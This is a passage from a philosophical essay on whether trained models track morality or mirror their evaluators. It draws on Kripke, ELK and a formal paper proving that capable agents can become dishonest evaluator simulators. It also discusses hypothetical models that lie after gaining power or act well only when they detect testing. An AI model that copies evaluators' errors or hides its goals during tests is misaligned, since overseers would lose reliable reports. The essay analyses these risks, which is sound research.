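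This conclusion is also easier to accept than the original, because nobody can seriously believe that they have never meant anything. A developer could believe that a network follows no rule, and that its outputs are marks that people give meaning to, and still want to predict them.

Premise 1 is at least as plausible for a network as for a person. The main reason to reject it for people is that they seem to know what they mean without inferring it from other facts, and nobody knows what a network's states mean in that way. A network can output a sentence about what it means by "wrong", but the sceptic can ask the same question about the words in that sentence.

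Premise 2 combines two requirements, extension and normativity, that a developer may want to separate. A developer needs only the extension of the model's learned function to predict whether the model will condemn harm to an unfamiliar victim. The normativity condition matters once someone says that the model made a mistake or misapplied a rule it had learned.

A network differs most from Kripke's speaker on premise 3. It produces its output by a fixed series of arithmetic operations on the input and the weights. If the developer freezes the weights and always takes the most probable output, each input has exactly one output. (If the developer samples outputs at random instead, the weights fix the probabilities.) A language model also accepts only texts up to a maximum length, composed from a finite vocabulary, so it has finitely many possible inputs. The extension of the function it computes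 is therefore determinate, although nobody could write it out.

There are infinitely many pairs of numbers, and most are too large for anyone to take in during a lifetime. Kripke can therefore define a function that differs from addition only for those pairs, and no answer his speaker would ever give distinguishes the two. A similar problem arises if someone says that a network computes addition over all the integers. For moral verdicts, however, we need only consider cases that can be described in a text within the network's length limit, and the weights determine its verdict on every such text.

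However, the weights fix an output for each text, while M and H assign verdicts to cases. The model can be compared with M and H only if its verdict on a case stays the same when the case is reworded.

### Errors by the model's own standard

Suppose a model's verdicts are stable in this way, and a developer has run it on all 32 cases and found that its outputs match H. If "computes H" means only that the outputs match, the mirror hypothesis is true. But people also use "computes" in a way that allows for mistakes, as when they say that a child is adding but forgot to carry. In that sense, the model might be following H without error, or following M and making mistakes on four cases.

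The second description is plausible, since most people would describe the evaluators that way. Their verdicts also match H. If that showed that by "wrong" they just mean whatever H condemns, they would be right about every unfamiliar victim and would have no blind spot. Anyone who says that they make moral mistakes is judging them by a standard that their verdicts do not match.

Kripke raises the same problem for people's dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who systematically fails to carry and so answers "28" to 19 + 19. Smith's answers exactly match a function that adds without carrying, so the claim that Smith means addition and is getting it wrong needs some justification other than those answers.

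A full list of a model's outputs does not settle which rule it follows. Exactly one function makes every output on the list correct, but if that function is always taken to be the rule, the model can never make an error. If some errors are allowed, the rule is underdetermined again. Suppose a rule remains a candidate as long as the model departs from it on at most four of the 32 cases. Then 41,449 functions are candidates for the model whose outputs match H, and M is one of them. The weights determine what the model outputs, but they don't determine how many errors to allow or which outputs are errors.

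This limits what the sceptic's argument can show about a trained model. Premise 3 is false if the fact only has to fix which output the model gives for each input it can accept. The premise remains a serious claim about whether anything makes some of those outputs incorrect by the model's own standards.

### Meaning as a primitive fact

Non-reductionists reject premise 1. They hold that people do mean addition by "plus", and that nobody can explain this fact without appealing to meaning or understanding. On this view, the sceptic's search fails because it looks for some other kind of fact that meaning consists in. Barry Stroud, who defends this view, says nothing could satisfy the sceptic's demand, since it asks for facts that a person could recognize without already understanding a language, but that would still tell them what it is correct to say.

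Kripke considered this reply and called it desperate. He found it mysterious how a finite state could cover indefinitely many cases, and he thought the reply did not explain why people are confident about what they mean. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian replies that Kripke needed to argue that properties of meaning are objectionably strange, and did not do so. John McDowell goes further and denies that understanding always involves interpretation. If a person can grasp a rule without interpreting anything, the regress of instructions never begins.

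Boghossian has more recently raised another form of the regress. Following a rule seems to require inferring what the rule demands in the case at hand. But inference is itself rule-following, so it would require a further inference, and so on. Miller answers that someone trained in a practice applies its rules directly, without inference. This fits how people add small numbers, but it is also close to saying that rule-following has no further explanation, which non-reductionists accept and their critics find unsatisfying.

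Non-reductionism allows that a model could mean *wrong* by "wrong", even if its outputs match H. But it gives little help in deciding whether a particular model does. Non-reductionists can start from examples in which everyone agrees that people mean something, but whether networks mean anything is in dispute. Some versions also seem to count against networks. On Miller's view, the content of a person's intention depends partly on their being human, because human nature all but guarantees that ordinary training will succeed. Developers have no such guarantee about a network, because they do not know what its training will produce on new cases.

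Some non-reductionists also hold that facts about meaning do not supervene on anything else, so two things could be alike in every other respect and still differ in what they mean. If this were true of networks, two copies of a model with identical weights and histories could follow different rules, and no test or inspection could reveal the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that non-reductionists need not accept this view. Those who reject it can hold that the weights and history settle what the model means, but they must still explain which weights and histories go with which meanings.

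### The sceptical solution

According to the solution that Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein, no fact makes it true that someone means addition by "plus", but talk of meaning does not need such a fact. The solution describes when people may properly assert "Jones means addition" and how asserting it is useful to them, rather than what would make it true.

Roughly, people may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with theirs often enough, especially on easy sums, and his wrong answers are not bizarre. This is useful because it tells them whom they can rely on. In Kripke's example, a shopper hands a grocer a note reading "five red apples" and gets five red apples. They can treat each other as meaning the same by "five" because their dealings go smoothly, and they would stop doing so if the grocer began to count in a quus-like way.

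On this account, a person considered in isolation can't follow a rule. A Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth may feel sure that "green" applies to a blue object. Nobody is there to disagree, so whatever seems right to Crusoe is right. There is no difference between using the word correctly and incorrectly. In a community, other people can say that Crusoe has made a mistake.

Boghossian doubts that a community is necessary. People could permit the claim that Jones means addition if Jones has given the sum in reply to most queries so far. That condition mentions only Jones and arithmetic, and Kripke's sceptic never disputed the facts of arithmetic. Boghossian also notes that the solution only describes how people talk about meaning. Even if their practice refers to a community, it would not follow that every possible language must.

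Another objection applies the sceptic's argument to assertions about meaning. If there are conditions under which people may say "Jones means addition", then some rule governs that sentence. The sceptic can invent a quus-like alternative that agrees with this rule until next year, and ask which of the two rules people are following. Kripke replies that he is only describing a practice and must use some language to describe it. This is fair, but if his account only describes the practice, it can't also explain what makes any use of words correct.

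### When the evaluators are the community

Under the sceptical solution, evaluators may say that a trained model means *wrong* by "wrong" once its verdicts agree with theirs in enough cases. Training is designed to produce this agreement, so they could say this of both a model that computes M and a model that computes H.

On the four disputed cases, the evaluators correct the M model when it condemns harm to an unfamiliar victim, but they never correct the H model. They may still say that the M model means what they mean by "wrong", since it agrees with them on 28 of the 32 cases, but they will add that it makes odd mistakes about strangers. By this standard, an individual evaluator can be wrong because the others can object, but a verdict that all the evaluators share can't be wrong because none of them will object to it.

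Simon Blackburn objected to Kripke that if whatever seems right to Crusoe is right for him, the same holds for the community. Wright (1984) similarly held that the community does no better than the lone speaker at securing objective meaning, though a thinner notion of correctness may survive. The evaluators are a particularly small and like-minded community, so the objection applies more strongly to them than to English speakers as a whole.

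The sceptical solution concerns when people may say what someone means, so it does not imply that harming unfamiliar people is permissible, or that M and H are the same function. Kripke did not claim that a community's acceptance makes 125 the sum of 68 and 57, and the solution does not imply that evaluators' approval makes an act permissible. It does, however, leave the evaluators with no occasion to say that the model has gone wrong by copying them.

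Boghossian's condition would not give them one either. Under its moral counterpart, people may say that the model means *wrong* if it has given the correct verdict in most cases so far. The condition refers to correct verdicts, not the evaluators' verdicts, but evaluators who apply it will use their own judgment of which verdicts are correct.

Enlarging the community would change the result. The unfamiliar victims use moral words too, and if they took part they would object to the H model's verdicts but not to the M model's. So the sceptical solution makes the description of a model depend on who gets to correct it, but doesn't say who should. A developer who thinks the victims ought to be included needs a moral reason, which the original evaluators might not accept.

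### Adding numbers longer than the training examples

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use Kripke's argument to challenge the usual way of evaluating language models. They compare a model's training data to the speaker's finite past. Success on a benchmark, even one with unfamiliar kinds of examples, only adds a finite number of cases, so it can't establish that the model has learned the general rule. They also point out that other people keep correcting a human speaker, while a benchmark only compares a model's answers with a fixed record of past judgments.

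They are right about benchmarks, but Goodman's riddle is enough to make that point, which is about what a finite set of results is evidence for. Kripke's argument does not support their stronger conclusion that we have a reason not to expect models to learn rules from finite use. People learn to add from finitely many examples, and the sceptic's argument would apply just as well to a model that added numbers of any length perfectly.

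Their experiments are informative apart from Kripke. They trained several small language models on 50,000 additions each, with numbers of up to n digits, and then tested them on longer numbers. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. Besides training on plain text, they tried giving the models extra help: a special encoding of numbers by column, additional numerical features, or a marker for each digit's column position. Some of the results were:

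| Model | n | Help given | Up to n digits | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | none | 30.18% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| GPT-2 small | 6 | column encoding | 99.50% | 58.34% | 1.36% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | none | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | numerical features | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | column positions | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
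| Lucie-7B | 30 | none | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | numerical features | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

These models are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so their results provide little evidence of how well current AI can add. The results are more useful as a real example of a network that matches a rule on familiar inputs and departs from it on unfamiliar ones.

In the extensional sense, the models did compute something quus-like. Barman and colleagues always took the most probable output, so each model had a definite answer to every long addition, and most of those answers were not the sum. But the scores do not show which function each model computed, because a model that answered "5" every time and a model that got only the last digit wrong would both score zero.

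It is harder to say whether the models were following a quus-like rule or following addition and failing to carry it out. Barman and colleagues argue that a learner with the right rule should get worse gradually as the numbers grow, and the scores do fall too steeply for ordinary slips. Qwen3-0.6B got 76% right up to 20 digits, and if its errors had been independent slips, equally likely at every digit, it would still have got more than half right at 22. But a model could also fail suddenly because it can't tell which digits belong in the same column at lengths absent from its training, however well it has learned to add within columns.

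The column markers give this explanation some support. They supply no procedure for carrying, yet they raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on the longest numbers from zero to 34.20%. But Barman and colleagues trained the model with those markers, so it was a different model from the one that failed. Its success does not show that the failed model had learned to add and only lost its place. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the number and whether it can apply the procedure, and that their experiments do not fully separate the two.

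In another experiment, they gave larger models a step-by-step procedure for addition in the prompt, so that the models wouldn't have to learn the rule, and asked them to record every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's fell from 82% to 0%. So a model can fail on long inputs even when the prompt states the rule correctly, and the models in the earlier tests may also have failed in carrying out the rule.

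But the correct answers were no better evidence that a model was following the rule. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct sums at five digits, only 24 came with a correct record of the steps. Asked for 55900 + 40560, it wrote down steps that would have led to 100000 and then gave the right answer, 96460, so it must have reached that answer some other way.

Calling any of these results a failure to execute addition assumes that addition is the standard. Barman and colleagues could reasonably assume this, because they had asked the models to add and could calculate every sum. The evaluators in the five-feature example could compare the model's answers only with their own verdicts. The M model's score would fall from 100% to 75% on the 16 cases with unfamiliar victims, and the evaluators would take this for a failure to learn the rule.

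## Proofs that correct training feedback does not guarantee a tracker

Evaluators who can check a model only against their own verdicts face the same problem with facts they cannot observe. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a model to tell people what it knows about events its trainers cannot see. Factual questions are a useful place to start because people disagree less about what makes an answer correct than they do for moral questions.

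### The direct translator and the human simulator

In the report's main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the footage that would follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions they would approve. Some of these actions are too complicated for people to follow. One sequence might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. But the predictor could hardly have predicted that footage without somehow representing the tampering, so its trainers would like to ask it what happened.

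To do this, they add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on easy scenarios, where people can work out everything from the footage and the actions, and hope it will also answer correctly in hard ones.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. They assume that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The direct translator converts the values of the predictor's variables into values of the people's variables. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is. The direct translator then searches the points for the diamond and reports its location. The human simulator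 uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude. If faked footage would convince a person that the diamond is safe, the human simulator will report that it is safe.

In the easy scenarios, both reporters give the same answers and so have the same training error. But if people mislabel a scenario, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not, so training favours the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside and concentrate on training with only correct labels. They do not argue that this training would produce the human simulator. They want a method that works even in the worst case, so they keep looking if a method has one plausible way to fail.

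The human simulator is a factual counterpart of a model that computes H. The direct translator corresponds less closely to a model that computes M, because it reports what the predictor represents, and that could be wrong.

### Causal influence diagrams and honest answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically. They represent training with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows show direct influence. Chance nodes stand for features of the world, decision nodes for the AI system's choices, and utility nodes for the reward it receives in training. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means the system has that variable's value when it chooses. Variables with such arrows are observable to the system, and all others are latent.

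Suppose a system answers questions about the weather from a report that lists temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Whether the sun was shining affected these measurements, but the report does not mention it, so sunshine is latent for the system. It is also latent for the developers, who see only the same report. They cannot reward an answer about sunshine for being true, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

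A policy specifies which answer to give for each input. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as something that assigns a policy to every possible distribution of the environment's variables, so the definition covers how the agent would adapt if conditions changed. An agent is robustly capable if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under every distribution. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows no wind, and the developers check answers against a different weather station. Once a robustly capable agent learned of the fault, it would stop repeating the gauge's reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

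Friedl and colleagues use "belief" for what an agent's own model of the environment makes probable. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if and only if, for every possible value ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations),

where the probabilities come from the agent's model. An answer is truthful if and only if Y really has the value y. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes repeat their mistakes, and those calls are honest but not truthful. A referee who wrongly suspects the linesmen of taking bribes may honestly overrule a correct call. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations are enough to identify the true value.

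The tracking hypothesis is about truth rather than honesty. A model that shared the evaluators' blind spot would honestly answer "not wrong" about harm to an unfamiliar victim, and the mirror hypothesis would be true of it. A training method that guaranteed honesty would therefore produce a tracker only if the model's own best guesses about morality followed M.

### When evaluators make learnable mistakes

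Friedl and colleagues next add the evaluator to the diagram. The evaluator reaches a verdict on each question, and the agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches that verdict and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is called an evaluation simulator, or a human simulator if the evaluator is a person.

The evaluator's mistakes are learnable if, on some question in training, the verdict that the evaluator is most likely to give differs from the answer that is most likely to be true. Both likelihoods depend on what the agent can observe. Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. The proof has four steps:

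1. The agent's reward depends only on whether its answer matches the evaluator's verdict.
2. The optimal policy is therefore to give the evaluator's most likely verdict, even on a question where the most likely true answer is different.
3. A robustly capable agent follows the optimal policy. By an earlier theorem of Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, it also has an accurate model of its environment, so it believes the true answer.
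4. On that question, therefore, the agent gives an answer that it does not believe.

Not every mistake is learnable in this sense. Suppose the evaluators misjudge harm to unfamiliar victims 40% of the time, and nothing the model observes predicts when. Answering "wrong" then earns the reward 60% of the time and "not wrong" earns it 40% of the time, so the correct answer is still optimal. If the evaluators misjudged these cases 80% of the time, "not wrong" would be optimal.

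Giving the model more information can also let it learn the evaluators' mistakes. Suppose the 40% of judgments that are mistaken are the ones made in the afternoon, when the evaluators are tired. A model that is not given the time can do no better than always answering "wrong". A model that is given the time can earn the reward on every case by answering "wrong" in the morning and "not wrong" in the afternoon. It predicts the evaluators better than the first model does, but its afternoon answers are morally mistaken.

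The theorem goes beyond underdetermination, because M no longer fits the labels and H does. But ruling out M does not establish H. Suppose the evaluators in the five-feature example label the 16 familiar cases correctly and mislabel one of the four disputed cases as "not wrong". Then 2^15 = 32,768 functions fit all 17 labels. One is H, and another agrees with M everywhere except on the mislabelled case. A model that computed the second function would have copied one mistake but would still condemn harm to unfamiliar victims in the other three disputed cases, which is close to what the tracking hypothesis claims.

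The formal proof is consistent with this. It concerns the distributions used in training, and it counts an agent as dishonest if even one of its answers is dishonest. It shows that an optimal agent copies the evaluator's mistakes that it could learn from those distributions. An agent that matches the evaluator optimally under every distribution is by definition an evaluation simulator everywhere, but success in training does not show that a model is such an agent.

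The theorem also requires the agent to be optimal, and trained networks usually are not. If one label in a thousand is a learnable mistake, a model that computes M still matches 99.9% of the labels, and copying the mistakes would raise its score by only a tenth of a percentage point. Whether a network would learn to copy them for so small a gain depends on the learner and on how long the developer trains it. Delphi, for comparison, disagreed with its crowdworkers on 7.2% of held-back examples, though some of those disagreements may have been noise that no model could predict. For real networks, then, the theorem identifies a pressure towards the mirror hypothesis, which grows with the share of labels that contain predictable mistakes.

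### When every training label is correct

Theorem 5.2 concerns evaluators who make no mistakes in training. Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels, all of which are right. A model that has learned to predict correctness and one that has learned to predict the engineer's labels are both optimal on the training examples. If they later receive code with subtle faults that the engineer would not notice, the first will report the faults and the second will pass the code.

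Passing the faulty code would be a case of goal misgeneralization. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as goal-misgeneralizing if it is robustly capable at the training objective in training, but on new distributions is robustly capable at some other objective and does very badly at the intended one. A model that passes the faulty code may be predicting the engineer perfectly. The definition excludes models that only lose skill, such as the small language models that failed to add long numbers, which did not become good at any other recognisable task.

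The word "recognisable" is needed because the definition does not restrict the other objective. For any model, someone can write an objective that rewards exactly the outputs the model gives. Every failure would then count as skilful pursuit of a different goal, just as a model can never make an error if we always take its rule to be the function that matches its outputs. This does not affect the theorems, because they use one particular alternative objective, matching the evaluator.

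The argument for Theorem 5.2 can be laid out as follows:

1. Under every distribution used in training, the evaluator's verdict is the best available guess about the truth. The same policies are therefore optimal for giving the best guess about the truth and for matching the evaluator.
2. Under some other distribution, the evaluator makes mistakes, so a policy that is optimal for matching the evaluator does very badly at giving the truth.
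3. Some possible agent is optimal at matching the evaluator under every distribution. By premise 1, it is also robustly capable in training.
4. The training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training. This means that, for all the developers know, it may output any of them.
5. Therefore, the training strategy may output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

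The first three premises hold in the five-feature example if the developer trains only on familiar victims. The blind spot can be small, because the argument needs only one distribution on which the model fails. A model that computes H is right in 87.5% of the 32 cases, but it is always wrong on a distribution containing only the four disputed cases.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4, that training may output any agent that does perfectly on the training cases. An evaluation simulator does perfectly on them, so training may output one. The premise doesn't establish how likely this is, since "may" is compatible with a one-in-a-million chance as well as a 99% chance.

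The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no strategy using only feedback on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. This does not follow without premise 4. Suppose a learner always picks the function that depends on the fewest features among those that fit its labels. Given the 16 familiar cases, it will certainly pick M, because M is the only function that fits them using just harm and consent. It receives feedback only on its verdicts, but it is not indifferent between M and H. However, if the correct standard contained an exception that the evaluators overlooked, the same preference would make the learner certain to pick the evaluators' function. So an inductive bias can take a learner outside the theorem, but whether the learner picks M depends on how the bias ranks M and H, and the theorem does not cover how real networks rank them.

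Developers could also avoid this problem by giving feedback on a model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues assume that developers usually cannot observe an agent's beliefs, but they suggest that interpretability research, which studies how networks compute their outputs, might supply such feedback. A developer who could tell that a model reached its answers by predicting the evaluator could reject the model even if all its training answers were correct. How well this works depends on how much developers can learn by examining a network's internals.

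### Moral mistakes made with full information

The evaluator in Friedl and colleagues' main formula has a correct model of the world and reasons from it perfectly, so it errs only when it lacks information. The evaluators in the five-feature example do not fit this formula. They can see that an act harms an unfamiliar victim who has not consented, and whether the act is wrong depends on nothing else. An evaluator who fitted the formula would be certain that the act was wrong, so H would be identical to M and the example would contain no disputed cases.

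People often make moral mistakes even when they know the relevant facts. Many defenders of slavery knew that enslaved people suffered and had not consented, and still judged slavery permissible. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is too optimistic, and say that a fuller treatment would give the evaluator its own model of the world, which could be false.

The repair looks straightforward, because both proofs depend on where the evaluator's verdicts differ from the truth, not on why. Defining H as the rule that generates the evaluator's verdicts would preserve the conclusions about which answers earn the most reward.

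The conclusion about dishonesty is harder to apply to morality. It relies on the result that a robustly capable agent has an accurate model of its environment. This is plausible for the weather because sunshine affects the temperature, so an agent that must predict well under all conditions has to take sunshine into account. To predict the evaluators' moral verdicts, a model must represent harm, consent and familiarity. It needs a further variable for wrongness only if wrongness itself influences something the model has to predict, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. An optimal model might therefore reproduce H without being dishonest, because it would have no belief about whether harming strangers is wrong.

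A related assumption is that the agent and its evaluators divide the world into the same variables. Friedl and colleagues grant that it is unclear what an honest answer would be when a question is about something with no counterpart in the agent's model. Christiano and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by asking about things they describe as not "philosophically fraught", such as camera tampering, but wrongness is a much harder case.

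Developers can sometimes escape the problem for factual questions by getting better instruments. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers first inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle saw it through a telescope and corrected its calculated position by one degree. Evaluators can likewise gather more facts about an act, such as how much the victim suffered. But in the five-feature example they already have all the relevant facts, and no instrument would show them that the act is wrong. They would have to reason better or listen to other people, and a developer could not easily tell from the labels whether they had.

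### Arvan's impossibility argument

A finding that training may produce an evaluation simulator leaves open that it usually produces something better. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, draws a much stronger conclusion. The article, which the philosopher Marcus Arvan wrote for Scientific American, summarises a paper of Arvan's in the journal *AI & Society*. Arvan calls a system aligned if human values guide its behaviour, and argues that nobody can reliably achieve this with large language models. The argument runs roughly as follows:

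1. People can put a language model in so many situations that the number of functions it could have learned is, for practical purposes, infinite.
2. To know that a model is aligned, researchers would have to know how it will behave in situations they have not tested. These include some that they cannot safely test, such as real control over critical infrastructure.
3. All their evidence, whether from testing a model or from inspecting its network, comes from a tiny share of the possible situations.
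4. Whatever the evidence is, infinitely many misaligned functions fit it as well as an aligned one does.
5. Therefore, no evidence can show that a model has learned an aligned function.
6. Therefore, nobody can reliably align a language model.

To support premise 4, Arvan compares the function "tell humans the truth" with one that tells the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies. Before that date, both functions fit the same data. The date has now passed, but this makes little difference to the argument, since anyone can substitute a later one, as Goodman could have done with t.

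Taken literally, the claim about infinity in premise 1 is too strong, because a language model accepts only finitely many inputs. But the argument only needs there to be too many inputs to test.

The example in premise 4 is weaker than it looks. A network with fixed weights performs the same arithmetic on a given input whatever the date is. It can begin to lie on a certain day only if something in its input indicates the date or someone changes its weights. Developers know this from how networks run, without testing a model on every future day. A model could still behave differently when its input indicates that it has gained power, which is a more serious worry and does not depend on the date.

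Conclusion 5 does not follow from the premises before it. Two hypotheses can fit the same evidence even when the evidence supports one of them much better. Every emerald examined before t fits "all emeralds are grue", but people are still right to expect the next one to be green. To rule out this possibility, Arvan would need the further premise that evidence supports a hypothesis only if it eliminates every alternative. By that standard, an engineer could never know that a bridge will hold tomorrow, because every test so far also fits the hypothesis that it will hold only until midnight.

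The step from 5 to 6 has a different problem. Even if nobody can confirm which function a model has learned, the model may have learned an aligned one. The training method could also be reliable, meaning that it usually produces aligned models. Conclusion 5 is about what anyone can know, so conclusion 6 needs a further claim about what training produces.

The number of misaligned functions could supply that claim, by making misalignment overwhelmingly probable, only if every function that fits were equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald rejected this assumption in Wolpert's reading of the no-free-lunch theorem. It can also be tested. If a developer trained a model on 12 of the familiar cases and every function that fitted them was equally likely, the model would get all four of the remaining familiar cases right only 1 time in 16. Trained models regularly do far better than chance on held-back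 cases, as Delphi did, so the functions that fit are not equally likely.

Infinitely many misaligned functions can also have a low total probability. If the first has a probability of 0.5%, the next 0.25%, the next 0.125% and so on, their probabilities add up to 1%.

### Whether people would also be impossible to interpret

If Arvan's argument worked, it would seem to show that nobody can know what another person means or values, because each premise about the model has a counterpart that is just as true of people. Suppose a colleague has always told the truth. Other people have seen her in very few of the countless situations she could face, and nobody has seen how she would behave with power over humanity. Everything she has done fits both the hypothesis that she values honesty and the hypothesis that she will be honest until next January and then lie.

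Kripke's argument supports the comparison because it was about people from the start. In some respects, researchers have better evidence about a model than about a person. They can copy the model, run the copies on thousands of cases and record every number the network computes. If people sometimes know what their colleagues value, then finite evidence can be enough for knowledge even when it also fits other hypotheses. In that case, the same form of argument cannot show that knowledge of a model is impossible.

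The Scientific American article does not answer this objection directly, but its ending suggests a possible reply. Arvan writes that adequately aligned behaviour can be achieved only as it is among people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. He could therefore accept that people do not know each other's values, and say that they manage by controlling each other's incentives.

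Arvan's proposal needs the kind of prediction that the argument rules out. Incentives work only if people can predict how others will respond to them. All the evidence that punishment deters a person also fits the hypothesis that it will deter them only until next January. If such hypotheses prevent anyone from knowing that a model is aligned, they also prevent anyone from knowing that deterrence will work on a model or a person.

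A better reply is that people know more about each other than what they observe in behaviour. They share a biology and similar childhoods, and each can draw on their own experience of valuing things. This makes some hypotheses about a colleague much more plausible than others before she has done anything. Nobody has comparable background knowledge about a neural network, which may do well on the same tests for very different reasons. This difference justifies more caution about models. But if the reply is right, background knowledge can favour one hypothesis over another that fits the same behaviour. How much of that knowledge researchers can acquire about networks is an empirical question that no proof can settle in advance.

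Arvan also argues, without relying on counting functions, that language models can recognise that they are being tested and give the responses they predict will satisfy the experimenters. A model with bad goals would have a reason to do this, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence of good goals. Unlike the hypothesis about midnight on 1 January, the hypothesis that a model is doing this explains why the tests went well and identifies what would end the good behaviour. It is closer to the mirror hypothesis, since under both a model's answers depend on what its evaluators will approve. People conceal their aims for similar reasons, and others sometimes catch them by observing them when they think nobody is watching.

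## What a tracker would track: moral patterns and the meaning of "wrong"

A model can learn M from examples only if the cases that M classes as wrong have enough in common for the model to generalize to new cases. In the five-feature world they do, because M returns "wrong" exactly when there is harm without consent. Nobody has found a formula for actual morality that most philosophers accept, and some doubt that there is one. Shapelessness is the thesis that the things a moral term applies to share no pattern that can be stated in non-moral terms.

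The five-feature world also shows what would follow if the thesis were true. There are 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) ways to label the 32 cases "wrong" or "not wrong", and only 112 of these functions depend on two features or fewer. A learner that knew M was one of the 112 could work out all of M from the 16 familiar cases. If the wrong acts instead formed an arbitrary list, the labels on those 16 cases would give the learner no information about the other 16.

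### McDowell's outsider

The thesis goes back to John McDowell's 1981 essay "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". Non-cognitivists hold that moral statements mainly express attitudes rather than beliefs. Many of them divide the meaning of a word like "courageous" into a description, which determines the acts it applies to, and an attitude towards those acts. Croom, in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, gives an example from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. An imaginary people, the Kumi, glory in killing outsiders in the face of danger and call such acts "gopa". A visitor could learn to predict which acts the Kumi call gopa without seeing anything glorious in them.

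McDowell doubts that real moral words work like this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a moral word divides into a description and an attitude, the description alone determines which acts the word applies to.
2. An outsider who grasped the description could then predict how people would apply the word to new acts, without understanding why they care about those acts.
3. People assume that this must be possible because they picture a rule as a set of rails, laid down independently of anyone's reactions, which a competent speaker's mind runs along.
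4. Wittgenstein's remarks on rule-following discredit this picture. People continue a series in the same way because of their training and shared reactions, and nothing further in their minds guarantees it.
5. Therefore, nobody is entitled to assume that an outsider could master a moral word, or that the word divides in two.

Croom supports the conclusion with an example about courage. Someone who slaps crying babies in a hospital so that he can read in peace shows strength and determination in the face of conflict, but he isn't courageous. Requiring the determination to be appropriate would exclude him, but only by adding an evaluation to the description. Margaret Little makes a similar point about cruelty, which covers acts as different as kicking a dog and leaving someone off a guest list, but not performing a painful spinal tap.

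These examples show that short descriptions fail, but that doesn't establish shapelessness. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, finds no direct argument for the thesis in the literature, and notes that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it. Väyrynen also distinguishes a weaker version, that no non-moral pattern is part of a moral word's meaning, from a stronger one, that the things the word applies to share no such pattern, even one that people could discover only through long moral inquiry. If utilitarians are right, for example, all right acts maximize happiness, although "right" does not mean "maximizes happiness". Wittgenstein's remarks support the weaker version at most, but only the stronger one threatens the tracking hypothesis, because a learner needs the pattern to exist but doesn't need it to be part of the word's meaning.

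Gerald Lang rejects the step from premise 1 to premise 2. He argues that someone could separate the description from the attitude and still be unable to predict which acts the word applies to. Croom answers that McDowell was asking what an outsider could do in principle. This is a fair reading of McDowell, but it makes the argument less relevant to actual learners. People's responses to non-moral features might follow a pattern so intricate that no outsider ever masters it.

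Simon Blackburn, who gave shapelessness its name, replied to McDowell in the same 1981 volume by asking why shapelessness should trouble a non-cognitivist. Because people are complicated, the things that make them laugh may have nothing in common except that people laugh at them. Few would conclude that laughter detects a special property of the world. If moral verdicts also express reactions, the acts that provoke them may have nothing else in common. Shapelessness is therefore compatible with non-cognitivism and might even follow from it.

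Blackburn's reply also shows that shapelessness could affect H as much as M, since the evaluators' disapproval might follow no simple pattern in the acts themselves. But finite brains produce their verdicts, so a learner could in principle predict H by modelling the evaluators. It could learn M this way only if their reactions were a good guide to M.

A language model is also probably not an outsider in McDowell's sense. His outsider works from non-moral descriptions, while a model trained on human writing has also processed people's praise, excuses, arguments and apologies. J. E. J. Altham and Blomberg object to McDowell that someone could learn to apply a moral word by imagining its users' point of view without adopting it. Croom largely accepts this, provided the person comes to see why the acts call for some evaluation. If a model can do something equivalent, it could learn to apply "cruel"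 even if cruelty has no non-moral pattern. However, it could also have picked up the mistakes of the people whose writing it learned from.

### The argument from finite learning

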